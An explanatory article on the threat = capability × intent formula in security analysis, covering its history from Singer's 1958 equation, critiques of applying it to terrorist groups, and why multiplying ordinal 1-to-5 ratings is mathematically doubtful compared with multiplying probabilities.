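# Threat as Capability Times Intent

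## Capability, intent and what multiplying them does

Threat assessment is the part of intelligence and security work that tries to judge who might do harm, and how much. Analysts usually split a threat into two parts, the adversary's capability and the adversary's intent, and many of them write the relation as a multiplication:

threat = capability × intent

The American political scientist J. David Singer published an equation of this form in 1958, though intelligence agencies were already pairing capability with intent. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011), a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, traces the pairing through some sixty years of American, British and Australian practice. In *The origin of threat assessment*, Greenhough recalls that when she was a defence analyst, her colleagues widely accepted the equation as an adage. Homeland security agencies have since built it into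 longer formulas for risk, and people who estimate the dangers of artificial intelligence now multiply similar factors, although nobody has an instrument for measuring either capability or intent.

### The terms

Capability means what an actor could do if it tried. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines it as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective", and adds that an adversary's capability is its ability to attack with a particular method. A group that can build a car bomb may not know how to grow anthrax, and a single capability score for that group can't show the difference.

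Intent is an actor's purpose or willingness to do harm. The DHS entry for the word defines it as a state of mind or desire, then notes that analysts often use it for the likelihood that an adversary will attempt a particular type of attack. Desire and likelihood are different quantities, since someone may badly want to do something but never try because the attempt looks hopeless. Likelihood is hard to quantify, and it is not obvious what a number for desire would mean.

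A threat requires both capability and intent. A locksmith could open every front door on the street in a few minutes, but the neighbours do not worry, because the locksmith has no wish to rob them. Another man on the street would gladly rob them all but cannot break into a house, so he is not much of a danger either. That would change if the locksmith turned to burglary or the man learned to pick locks. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make the same point about terrorists in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005): "neither intentions without capabilities nor capabilities without intentions pose a threat". DHS uses the word "adversary" for an actor who may have the intent but lack the capability, so it would call the man who cannot break in an adversary but not yet a threat.

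In ordinary speech, a threat is the danger that an actor poses. Homeland security analysts often need a narrower definition that they can quantify. RAND measures threat as the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. One of its examples is the annual probability of an attack on a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon.

DHS defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on both the likelihood of the event and its consequences. RAND illustrates the difference between threat and risk by comparing an ordinary hotel with a fortified military base. If both are equally likely to face a car bomb, the threat to each is the same. But the bomb is more likely to do serious damage at the hotel, so the hotel's risk is higher if such damage would cause similar losses at both sites.

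### Product, sum and minimum

Multiplication is only one way to combine capability and intent into a single score. Suppose two actors are scored from 0 to 1 on each factor. Actor A, which could be a heavily armed state on mostly friendly terms, has capability 0.9 and intent 0.1. Actor B, such as a small group with modest weapons and a moderate grudge, has 0.3 on both. The table gives their combined scores under three rules, before and after a change in one factor.

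| | Product, A | Product, B | Sum, A | Sum, B | Minimum, A | Minimum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Intent up by 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Capability up by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Intent falls to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The top row alone shows that the choice of rule can change which actor ranks as more dangerous, even when nothing about either actor changes. Multiplying the scores puts A and B level, adding them puts A well ahead, and taking the lower of each actor's two scores rates B three times as dangerous as A.

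In the bottom row, a zero in one factor makes the product zero, however large the other factor is. People who defend multiplication usually have this property in mind. Under addition, A would still score 0.9 with no hostile intent, more than B scores with its grudge, and the locksmith would be the street's top suspect. Greenhough applies the property to the end of the Cold War, arguing that the threat went to zero because the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent, without any need to remove the weapons. Zero is too low, since the warheads were still there, but the example explains the formula's appeal, which is that it offers two separate ways to end a threat, disarmament and a change of purpose.

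The minimum also falls to zero when either factor does, so the zero alone is no argument for multiplying. The two rules differ above zero. The minimum depends only on the lower score, so A could double its arsenal and its minimum would stay at 0.1. The product depends on both factors, and raising either one adds the size of the increase times the other factor. An extra 0.1 of intent therefore adds 0.09 to A's score, doubling it, but only 0.03 to B's. An extra 0.1 of capability adds just 0.01 to A's score and 0.03 to B's. This fits a common intuition about well-armed friends, that one more warship hardly matters and a change of government might matter a great deal. With a sum, an extra 0.1 of either factor adds 0.1 whatever the level of the other.

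Capability and intent count equally in proportional terms, because raising either by 10% raises their product by 10%. Those figures therefore don't prove that A's intent is the more important factor. Adding 0.1 to A's intent has a larger effect because it doubles intent, while adding 0.1 to A's capability increases capability by only a ninth.

People who build composite indicators, such as national rankings that combine many statistics into one figure, discuss the same choice in terms of compensation, meaning how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides, describes the arithmetic mean as allowing perfect and constant substitution and the geometric mean as allowing only partial substitution. For two factors, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it ranks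 actors in the same order as the product does. If B's intent drops by 0.05, for example, B needs about 0.06 more capability to keep its product at 0.09. If A's intent drops by the same amount, A would need a capability of 1.8, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

The product has another advantage, less familiar than its treatment of zero. Suppose an agency decides to record intent on a scale from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, and triples every intent score to match. A used to have the higher sum and B the higher minimum, but now both have a sum of 1.2 and a minimum of 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 4, B has the higher sum and A the higher minimum, the reverse of the original result. Their products are equal on every scale. Changing the unit of one factor multiplies every product by the same number, so their order stays the same. Anyone who adds the scores or takes the lower one has already decided,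 perhaps without noticing, how much intent is worth one unit of capability.

Multiplication is not correct for every purpose. Adding is right when each part does its damage separately, as when a householder totals the losses from a fire and a flood. Taking the minimum makes sense when the weaker factor limits the result and any excess in the stronger one has no effect.

### What the numbers can be

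So far 0.9 and 0.3 have been given without a source, but which calculations are valid depends on how the numbers were obtained. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the operations used to create them, and two of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. A classic example is the hardness of minerals, and a threat rating of low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 is also ordinal. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, so a 2 is not twice a 1. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so one length can be twice another whether they are measured in inches or feet. Multiplying capability by intent assumes that both are measured on something close to a ratio scale.

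Stevens was less strict about this than his reputation suggests. He accepted that researchers often get fruitful results from statistics that an ordinal scale does not strictly permit, and mainly asked for caution about the conclusions. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the scheme as a guide to practice. The warning about "twice" holds whichever side is right. DHS makes a similar point when it says that analysts may represent qualitative estimates such as high, medium and low "numerically but not mathematically".

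Probabilities escape the difficulty, because zero means that the event cannot happen and 0.2 is twice 0.1. They bring three ideas of their own.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred, such as the chance that someone who catches pandemic flu dies of it. The chance that someone both catches the flu and dies of it is the chance of catching it times the chance of dying of it once caught.

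Two events are independent if the occurrence of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their separate probabilities. DHS gives the example of an attack that succeeds only if the guards fail to stop it, with probability 0.1, and the security equipment also fails, with probability 0.3. It assumes the two failures are independent, so an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the chance of an attempt is 0.05, the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015.

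Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 3 per cent chance of losing $1 million and otherwise no loss, the expected loss is $30,000.

The scores for actors A and B can now be given a definite meaning. Let intent be the probability that the actor attempts an attack this year, with at most one attempt, and let capability be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Each actor then has a 9 per cent chance of carrying out a successful attack within the year. If a success costs the victim $10 million, each represents an expected loss of $900,000, so the tie now reflects equal average losses rather than an accident of scoring. The two threats still differ, however. If the figures hold from year to year, A tries about once in a decade and nearly always succeeds, while B tries about three times in a decade and usually fails. A government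 might reasonably respond to them differently, for example by spending money on diplomacy with A and on guards against B.

Official practice does not always assign the terms this way. When DHS calculates risk, it generally includes both capability and intent in the probability that an adversary attempts an attack, and uses a separate term, vulnerability, for the probability that the attempt succeeds. Two analysts who both refer to "capability" may therefore be using it in different parts of the calculation.

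### Three uses of one formula

People use the formula to describe how threats look to others, to remind analysts what to look for, and to calculate. Arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different uses in mind.

As a description, the formula belongs to psychology. Singer's equation was about threat-perception, and its factors were estimated capability and estimated intent. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics, uses similar factors, the harm people believe an opponent can inflict and how likely they think the opponent is to inflict it. On his account, deterrence can misfire if the two sides hold different beliefs about either one. Such a description is true only if it matches how people perceive threats. If the officials watching actor A counted its tanks and ignored its friendliness, the product would describe their fears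 poorly, even if it were an excellent estimate of the danger.

The formula is probably most often used as a checklist. Vandepeer says explicitly that he is not accusing analysts of doing the arithmetic, and that the two terms have served for decades as a framework for thinking about threats. The multiplication sign then works as a strong "and", a reminder not to report on an adversary's missiles without asking what the adversary wants. Practitioners freely add items to the list. *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, a post on a security practitioner's blog, defines a threat as requiring intent, capability and opportunity. Vandepeer compares the pair with the detective's means, motive and opportunity, except that police mostly apply their list to a crime that has already happened, while intelligence analysts apply theirs to an attack that may never happen.

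Using the formula to calculate, for instance to divide a security budget among cities, requires much more. The numbers put into it have to be meaningful, and multiplication has to be the right way to combine the quantities they represent.

An objection that defeats one use of the formula may not affect another. If experiments showed that people add hostility and strength rather than multiply them, the formula would fail as psychology, but an insurer would have no reason to stop multiplying probabilities. If an agency's scores turn out to be merely ordinal, its calculated rankings are doubtful, but its analysts were still right to ask about both factors. Vandepeer objects to the formula's use as a checklist. He thinks the two-part model is too simple for loosely organised groups such as terrorist networks, and that analysts who work from it will miss things. An analyst could answer him by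 adding an item to the list, but that would not help someone whose numbers were meaningless to begin with.

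## Singer's 1958 equation and how it spread

Singer needed his equation for an argument about disarmament. His article, *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in March 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Vandepeer and Greenhough both reproduce the equation from page 94:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

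### Arms first or tensions first

The dilemma in the title is whether rival states must first reduce their arms or their tensions. Governments that distrust each other won't give up their weapons, which suggests that tension has to ease before anyone can disarm. But the weapons cause much of the distrust, which suggests that disarmament has to come first. The problem is closely related to the security dilemma, in which the arms one state buys for its own safety alarm its neighbours.

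As Greenhough explains, if perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, the two sides can eliminate it by bringing either factor alone to zero.

Singer focused on capability and concluded that states should transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations instead of dismantling them or converting them to other uses. A government that has handed over its missiles cannot fire them, whatever its intent, so its rival should lower its estimate of that government's capability. This works only if the rival believes that the government has not kept some missiles back.

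Removing weapons might also ease tension. Vandepeer reports that Singer thought each country's elite treats the other side's military capability as evidence of its intent. Leaders tend towards the cynical reading because wrongly trusting the other side could be disastrous. If that is right, transferring weapons lowers both factors in the equation, and it can begin before the two sides feel friendlier.

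But weapons are not the only evidence of intent. Singer considered how American decision-makers would see the Soviet Union, Britain and Egypt. Britain had a "formidable military establishment", yet they did not regard it as a threat. Egypt had no nuclear weapons, so even a hostile Egyptian government would have worried them much less than the Soviet Union did.

### Two estimates and a perception

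Singer's equation multiplies one government's estimates of another's capability and intent to give the threat the first government perceives. Such estimates can be far from the facts, as they were in the early Cold War.

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, a lead known as the missile gap. Vandepeer uses a declassified CIA review to list the evidence US analysts had. They watched activity at Soviet test ranges, studied a limited number of photographs from U-2 spy planes, and noted the launch of Sputnik and what Soviet leaders said about missile production. They also saw that the Soviets had cut bomber production, and assumed that the effort had moved to missiles. From 1961 regular satellite photography let analysts see missiles and launchers directly, and it turned out that the Soviets were not ahead. Until then Americans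 had perceived a large threat, as Singer's equation would predict, even though most of the missiles they feared did not exist.

Experts still disagree about how accurate the wider estimates were. Alfred Rolington, a writer on intelligence, says Western reports overestimated the Soviet threat by an average of two to one. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook, thinks American agencies made mistakes about missile forces but knew overall Soviet capabilities fairly well.

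Intent was harder to assess than capability. In 1946 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces assessments for the government, admitted that its view of Russian intentions was largely speculative because it had so little access to the leadership. Matthew Perl later compared British and American assessments from around 1950 and found that the two countries agreed about Soviet capabilities but not intentions. The Americans inferred intentions from Communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to what the Soviet Union did. In Singer's terms, the two allies multiplied the same capability by different estimates of intent, and so perceived different threats. This disagreement doesn't count against the equation, which describes perceived threat, but judging how dangerous the Soviet Union actually was requires knowing which ally was right about its intentions.

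Singer used "capability" to mean a state's military power, above all its nuclear weapons, and "intent" to mean its leaders' military designs on another state. A higher capability score therefore mainly meant more destruction. Greenhough compares this to a common risk assessment formula, the probability of an event times its impact, but cannot tell whether either field borrowed from the other. In that comparison, intent corresponds to the probability and capability to the size of the damage. A terrorism analyst who uses "capability" to mean the chance that an attack succeeds is using it for a probability rather than for the amount of damage.

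### Capability and intent before Singer

By 1958, intelligence staffs had been pairing capability and intent for about thirty years. The earliest British example Vandepeer cites is a 1928 paper on Germany's military situation by the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government. The historian Michael Goodman describes British intelligence as a purely military discipline, concerned with what an enemy could do and hardly at all with its political intentions, until it gradually began to change in the mid-1920s.

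In the United States, Edwin Schwien's manual *Combat Intelligence* (1936) discussed capabilities versus intentions on the battlefield, using the example of the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. A commander in that position must decide whether to prepare for everything the enemy could do or only for what it seems to be planning.

After 1945 analysts asked the same two questions about whole countries. The Joint Intelligence Committee called its August 1947 survey *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*. The survey covered the Soviet economy and capacity to wage war under capabilities, and went through intentions region by region. NSC-68, a policy paper that the US National Security Council gave President Truman in April 1950, compared Soviet intentions and capabilities with American ones. That November the CIA issued NIE-3, an estimate whose stated task was to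 assess Soviet capabilities and intentions, particularly when the USSR might be ready for a general war.

All these analysts used capability and intent as a checklist. Multiplying a capability score by an intent score would have been useless for some of their questions, such as when a war would start.

According to Vandepeer, Singer was the first to write capability and intent as an equation, and he did so in a publicly available journal. Vandepeer calls the two-part approach "Singer's model" for convenience, but thinks nobody could establish how much influence Singer had. The pairing would probably have spread without Singer, but the multiplication sign is the part most likely to have come from his article.

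### From perceived threat to threat

In 1998 Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, left perception out of the equation. He wrote in *Parameters* (Volume 28, Number 1), the journal of the US Army War College, that a threat "consists of capabilities multiplied by intentions" and is zero if either one is zero.

Like Singer, Betts used Britain as an example, and he added France. Both could destroy several dozen American cities with submarine-launched missiles, but US warning officers, whose job is to spot coming attacks, spent no time worrying about it. Libya and Iran, by contrast, might well have tried a nuclear attack if they could, but they did not yet have the means.

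Singer's equation is about governments' fears, but Betts's is about the danger itself, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what governments believe. The difference may only be due to brevity, since Betts's examples are still about what worries warning officers.

Singer's and Betts's equations give different results when an estimate is wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the United Nations Security Council satellite images as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Singer's equation fits this case well, because Washington's estimates of Iraqi capability and intent were both high and so was the threat it perceived. To give the right answer, Betts's equation needs Iraq's real capability, which outsiders could only estimate. Anyone who puts estimates into Betts's equation gets a perceived threat,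 as in Singer's, and may then report it as a measurement of the real threat.

Later writers have moved between the two versions without noting the difference. Övet (2020), in *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish article on how intelligence agencies assess terrorist threats, correctly presents Singer's equation as one about perception, but elsewhere calls threat = capability × intent the classic formula of security. Övet also credits the multiplication to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, probably because Vandepeer's thesis, which Övet draws on, opens with a quotation from Butler directly above the one from Betts.

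### Wide use and little scrutiny

Vandepeer found capability and intent almost everywhere he looked in American, British and Australian intelligence. In 1971 Australian defence planners judged it very unlikely that any Indonesian government would develop the capability or the intention for a serious attack on Australia within the decade. The British government concluded in 2009 that no state had both the intent and the capability to threaten the independence of the UK mainland, and it did not foresee one that would. By then the same governments were also describing terrorists in terms of capability and intent. US law uses both terms too, defining foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and people. Australian law is similar, but British law mentions actions and intentions and leaves out capabilities.

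He found very little criticism of the model. Official inquiries had the time and access to criticize it, but they tended to judge the agencies by the model the agencies already used. Philip Flood's 2004 inquiry into Australian intelligence concluded that the agencies should have known more about the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah's developing capabilities and intentions. An inquiry that starts from capability and intent can find that analysts assessed them badly, but it is unlikely to find that they were the wrong things to assess.

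Vandepeer's evidence that the equation is widely used consists mostly of passages in which officials mention both capability and intent, or substitutes such as "will", "means" and "motivation". Almost anyone writing about a dangerous group will mention what it wants and what it can do, so some of these passages may reflect ordinary English more than a shared theory. They also don't show how analysts reached their judgements. His evidence for the lack of scrutiny is stronger, because debate about the field's basic concept would have left a literature behind.

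Glen Segell, who wrote about intelligence methods after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, attributes the model's survival partly to staff turnover. Intelligence agencies have to train replacements, and newcomers who learn to look for intent and capability can start collecting and analysing information quickly. Segell also credits the approach with success. Vandepeer suggests that if recruits learn in their first weeks that threat means intent and capability, it is not surprising that few of them question it later.

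### Terrorist groups

Vandepeer's main complaint is that analysts took a model built for states and applied it to terrorists. He bases his case partly on the attacks on New York and Washington in 2001, Bali in 2002 and London in 2005.

An analyst has to know that an adversary exists before estimating its capability or intent. States such as the Soviet Union are known to exist, but terrorist groups hide, and new ones form. In 2006 Eliza Manningham-Buller, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said that her service and the police were dealing with some 200 networks and over 1,600 identified individuals. A year later her successor, Jonathan Evans, reported that the number of known individuals had risen by a quarter, and that MI5 believed there were about as many again whom it did not know. Analysts cannot use the formula to score a group they have not discovered, so that group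 does not appear on a ranked list of threats.

Capability is also harder to count. Satellites gave American analysts such a good view of Soviet hardware that President Johnson could say he knew how many missiles the enemy had. In 2001, nineteen men killed nearly 3,000 people with planes hijacked from two US airlines. An inventory of al-Qaeda's weapons would not have included those planes. In London, four British citizens set off home-made bombs, and 56 people died. When Vandepeer wrote in 2011, investigators thought the four probably had links to al-Qaeda but still could not confirm what the links were. An analyst would have had to choose between scoring the capability of four men and that of an international organisation, and the two scores would have been very different.

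The Bali bombs killed 202 people, 88 of them Australian. Frank Lewincamp, then director of Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, told a Senate inquiry that most of the reports his staff received had pointed to attacks on Java, another Indonesian island. An accurate score for Jemaah Islamiyah as a group would not have helped a tourist decide which island to avoid. Vandepeer argues that a threat is always a threat to someone or something, and that the model concentrates on the attacker and leaves the target to be assumed. RAND's narrower definition of threat at least requires the analyst to name a target and a period.

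Intelligence officials and scholars disagree about which factor terrorism has made harder to judge. Mike McConnell, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee in 2007 that capability had been easy to assess in the Cold War and intent difficult, but that terrorists' intent was clear and their capability was hard to assess. Jeffrey Cooper, writing for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, thought that small, agile adversaries required more attention to intentions and plans. Vandepeer regards this as a disagreement within the model, because both sides keep the two factors and differ only about which one to study.

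His criticisms are persuasive as a list of things the formula leaves out, but they do less to show that it caused the failures. No method of rating known groups can find hidden ones. Before all three attacks, analysts had more reports than they could read, many of them fragmentary or contradictory, which would have hurt them under any model. Intelligence agencies have failed in the same way with states. They could see armies gathering before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 and before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but they misread the purpose.

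Vandepeer's choice of cases is also a problem, because all three attacks succeeded and he does not compare them with plots that analysts using the same two terms helped to stop. He concedes that someone could count every foiled plot as a success for the model, and says he wants to identify its limits, not to prove it wrong. To show that the model itself causes analysts to make mistakes, someone would need to compare analysts who used it with analysts who used a different one.

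### Added terms

People who find two factors too few have usually kept both and added another. Richard Pilch, assessing the danger of a bioterrorist attack on the United States, used threat = vulnerability × capability × intent, where vulnerability is how open a target is to attack. He argued that the country is vulnerable because it is an open society, and that analysts must assume intent because nobody can determine it accurately. That left only capability to assess, and he ended by asking whether threat equals capability. If vulnerability and intent are the same for every adversary, ranking adversaries by the product gives the same order as ranking them by capability. Pilch also noted that vulnerability is more informative for a specific target, such as the New York subway, than for a whole country.

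Opportunity, another common addition to the equation, is a favourable time or occasion for an attack. Vandepeer points out that it is a property of neither the attacker nor the target. A crowded stadium with a broken gate is an opportunity only for someone who is nearby and knows about the gate, so an analyst who has not identified both the attacker and the target has little basis for assessing opportunity.

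In *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, Williams (2009) proposes a third factor, authority. He describes threat as the product of an adversary's capability, intent and authority to attack a specific target in a particular way, and argues that the adversary's culture and constituencies strongly influence the threat it poses. His example is al-Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction. A group's leaders might have a chemical weapon and want to use it, but hold back because the supporters they depend on would be appalled.

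Whether authority adds anything depends on what intent means. If intent is a desire, permission is separate and deserves its own factor. If intent is the probability that the group will attempt the attack, an analyst should already have lowered it to allow for the supporters' objections. An analyst who sets that probability at 0.1 because of the objections, and then multiplies it by 0.2 for weak authority, gets 0.02 and has counted the same restraint twice.

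Other versions add the terms instead of multiplying them. Joshua Sinai, who writes on terrorism, uses "intention + capability = threat", which Övet presents as similar to Singer's formula. A presentation from the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, adds capability, intent and opportunity. Both look more like checklists than calculations, so it hardly matters whether the terms are added or multiplied.

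Vandepeer asks how many factors would be enough, and doubts that more of them help when the attacker or the target is poorly defined. Övet agrees, and still regards capability and intent as the main ones. Extra factors also make scores hard to compare. If a group scores 0.5 for both capability and intent, the product is 0.25. Adding opportunity and vulnerability, each at 0.5, lowers the product to about 0.06, although the group is as dangerous as before.

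## When multiplying capability by intent is meaningful

Multiplying capability by intent makes sense when intent is the probability that an adversary attempts an attack and capability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Then

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

where P stands for probability. Many organisations multiply ratings from 1 to 5 instead, and those products are much harder to defend.

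### Multiplying probabilities

The equation rearranges the definition of conditional probability, so the two events do not have to be independent. Attempting an attack and succeeding at it could hardly be independent, because success requires an attempt.

The second term has to be conditional on an attempt being made. Suppose the guard at a warehouse is away one night in five, and a break-in works 90 per cent of the time when the guard is away and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. An auditor who tests the building on random nights will get in 26 per cent of the time, but a burglar who watches the building and comes only when the guard is away will get in 90 per cent of the time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the burglar tries this year, the probability of a successful burglary is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The auditor's figure would give 0.026, less than a third of that, because it includes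 nights when the guard is there, which the burglar avoids.

For an adversary who may try several times, analysts can multiply the expected number of attempts by the success rate. A gang that makes three attempts a year and succeeds at 30 per cent of them averages 0.9 successes a year. This average can exceed 1, unlike the probability of at least one success, which is about 0.66 here if the attempts do not affect one another.

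The equation leaves out the type of attack and how much harm it would do. Suppose a group will attempt at most one attack this year. It has a 45 per cent chance of trying a knife attack, which would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance of trying a radiological attack, which would succeed 1 per cent of the time. The probability of a successful attack is 0.36 + 0.0005, or about 36 per cent. If the group became ten times better at radiological attacks, the total would rise by less than half a percentage point, though this might be the most alarming news of the year. Analysts therefore need a separate calculation for each type of attack, and usually a further factor for its consequences.

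A single capability score for the group would also change with its intent. The group's attempts succeed about 72 per cent of the time across both methods, and that figure would fall if the group lost interest in knives, even though its members' skills had not changed.

Some security analysts, notably in Norway, have argued that probability does not suit deliberate acts and should be replaced by judgements of intention and capacity. They have a point if probability means how often something happens over many repetitions, because a terrorist plot cannot be rerun. But a probability can also express a degree of belief. An analyst who gives an attempt a probability of 0.1 is then as confident that it will happen as that a random draw from an urn of ten balls will produce one particular ball. An analyst who says that a group probably intends to attack is already expressing uncertainty, and a number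 makes the degree explicit. The number may rest on poor evidence, which makes the product less trustworthy, but the multiplication is still valid.

Risk researchers have also objected to formulas such as risk = asset × threat × vulnerability. They argue that threat and vulnerability are concepts, and that analysts can only multiply measures of them, such as the probability of an attack and the expected loss if it happens. A measure may capture its concept well or badly. The same applies to capability and intent, so anyone who uses the formula has to decide what to measure. Intent, for example, includes hatred, plans and patience, and the probability of an attempt reflects all of these without measuring any of them separately.

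### Multiplying scores from 1 to 5

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police advises Canadian government departments on physical security. Its *Threat and risk assessment guide* (2025) describes a method in which assessors rate assets, threats and vulnerabilities from very low to very high, convert each rating into a number using a predefined table, and multiply the three numbers. The threat rating combines likelihood with gravity, and gravity depends partly on the attacker's capabilities. If the product is above the department's risk tolerance, the assessors must propose more safeguards, so the result affects what the department spends.

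One AI company's safety framework uses a similar method, multiplying likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a risk score between 1 and 64. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 0 per cent on how precisely it defined its method, because it was unclear how anyone would arrive at the component scores.

But clear instructions for scoring would not be enough. Suppose analysts rate two actors on five levels, numbered 1 to 5. Actor A, the heavily armed and mostly friendly state, has low intent (2) and very high capability (5). Actor B, the small group with a moderate grudge, is medium on both (3 and 3). A's product is 10 and B's is 9, so A ranks as the greater threat. Now suppose the agency numbers the same levels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The order of the levels and the analysts' judgements haven't changed, but A's product is now 12 and B's is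 16, so B ranks higher.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number the levels of such a scale. The last three rows of the table use numberings from that list.

| Numbers for the five levels | Actor A | Actor B | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Equal |
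| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 × 0 = 0 | B |

The bottom row gives the worst result, because an actor rated very low on both factors would score 4, the same as one rated very high on both. Nobody would choose to multiply those numbers, but they label the order of the ratings as well as the numbers in the other rows do.

If one actor rates higher on one factor and at least as high on the other, its product will be higher whatever positive numbers label the levels, provided higher levels get higher numbers. A five-by-five grid has 25 cells and therefore 300 possible pairs. In 200 of them, one cell is at least as high on both factors, so anyone can see which is worse without multiplying. In the other 100, one cell is higher on capability and the other on intent. If the agency can number the two scales separately, it can make either cell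 have the higher product. Multiplying therefore adds information only for these 100 pairs, where the choice of numbers can determine the answer.

Engineers have the same problem with the risk priority number, which multiplies ratings for how severe a fault is, how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers checks on patients' radiotherapy, uses this number but acknowledges that multiplying ordinal ratings is not formally valid. It adds that a larger number does not necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low.

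A common defence of multiplying ratings is that some factors work as gates. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for harmful scientific answers from AI models, multiplies the severity of the question (1 to 5), a refusal term (0 if the model refuses, 1 if it answers), and a term for how usable the answer is and how much it adds to what was already available. The refusal term is sound, since a refusal should bring the score to zero however dangerous the question. But gating does not justify the spacing of the severity levels. An answer to a level 5 question scores 1.25 when the last term is at its minimum of 0.25, while an answer to a level 2 question scores 1.5 when that term is 0.75. If severity ran 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the first answer would score 4 and rank above the second, which would still score 1.5.

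### What measurement theory requires

Stevens offered a general test for such calculations. A statistic is acceptable only if it stays valid under every change to the scale's numbers that lets the scale still serve its purpose. An ordinal scale still serves its purpose after any change that keeps the order, but the products above do not stay valid under all such changes.

Multiplication needs a true zero as well as equal steps between the levels. Equal steps alone would make the ratings an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, on which people choose the zero for convenience. In the table, numbering the levels from 0 instead of 1 turns A's lead into a tie when the ratings are multiplied. When they are added, A leads by 7 to 6 if the numbering starts at 1 and by 5 to 4 if it starts at 0, though sums still depend on the units.

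An agency can avoid the problem by defining each level. Suppose that level 5 is near-certainty, and that each level below it is a tenth as likely as the one above. Each step on the scale is then a factor of ten, so the analyst should add the ratings. An actor rated 1 and 5 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack, while an actor rated 2 and 3 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Adding correctly ranks the first actor higher, 6 to 5, whereas multiplying ranks it lower, 5 to 6. Car makers use a scheme of this kind, in which, as Krisper describes it, engineers rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability on logarithmic scales and add the ranks.

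A ranking of cases by threat can be enough to justify multiplying capability by intent. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which derives numbers for separate factors from a ranking of their combinations. Analysts would judge whole cases, such as whether a weak, hostile state is more dangerous than a strong, indifferent one, without scoring capability or intent separately. If their judgements meet certain conditions, there are numbers for capability and intent whose products reproduce the ranking.

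One condition is that the levels of capability keep the same order at every level of intent. Another, called double cancellation, is easier to see in an example. Suppose analysts judge that

- a strong, irritated state is at least as dangerous as a middling, hostile one
- a middling, indifferent state is at least as dangerous as a weak, irritated one.

They must then also judge that a strong, indifferent state is at least as dangerous as a weak, hostile one. Otherwise no product can fit their judgments, because multiplying the two inequalities together and cancelling "middling" and "irritated" from both sides gives that conclusion.

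*Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement* (Luce and Narens, 1983) discusses a third condition, which many of the theory's main results assume. If one factor in any case changes to any other level, some level of the other factor must restore the case's original rank. A five-level scale cannot meet this condition, because no level of intent would make the least capable actor as dangerous as one at the top of both scales.

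Real judgements may also violate the conditions. A bigger navy makes a hostile state more dangerous, but it may make an ally less dangerous, because the ally would use it to help. Ranking capability levels by threat then gives opposite orders for enemies and allies. Birnbaum (1974) notes in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* that no order-preserving change of scale can make an additive model fit a reversal like this. A product of positive numbers can't fit it either, though a product could if allies had negative intent.

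Even when the conditions hold, the numbers represent the analysts' judgements, which may be consistent but wrong. The numbers also don't show how much worse one threat is than another. Luce and Narens point out that such products are fixed only up to a multiplying factor and a power. If 0.09 and 0.03 reproduce a ranking, so do their squares, but the ratio between them changes from three to nine. An analyst needs something like probabilities to say that one threat is three times as great as another.

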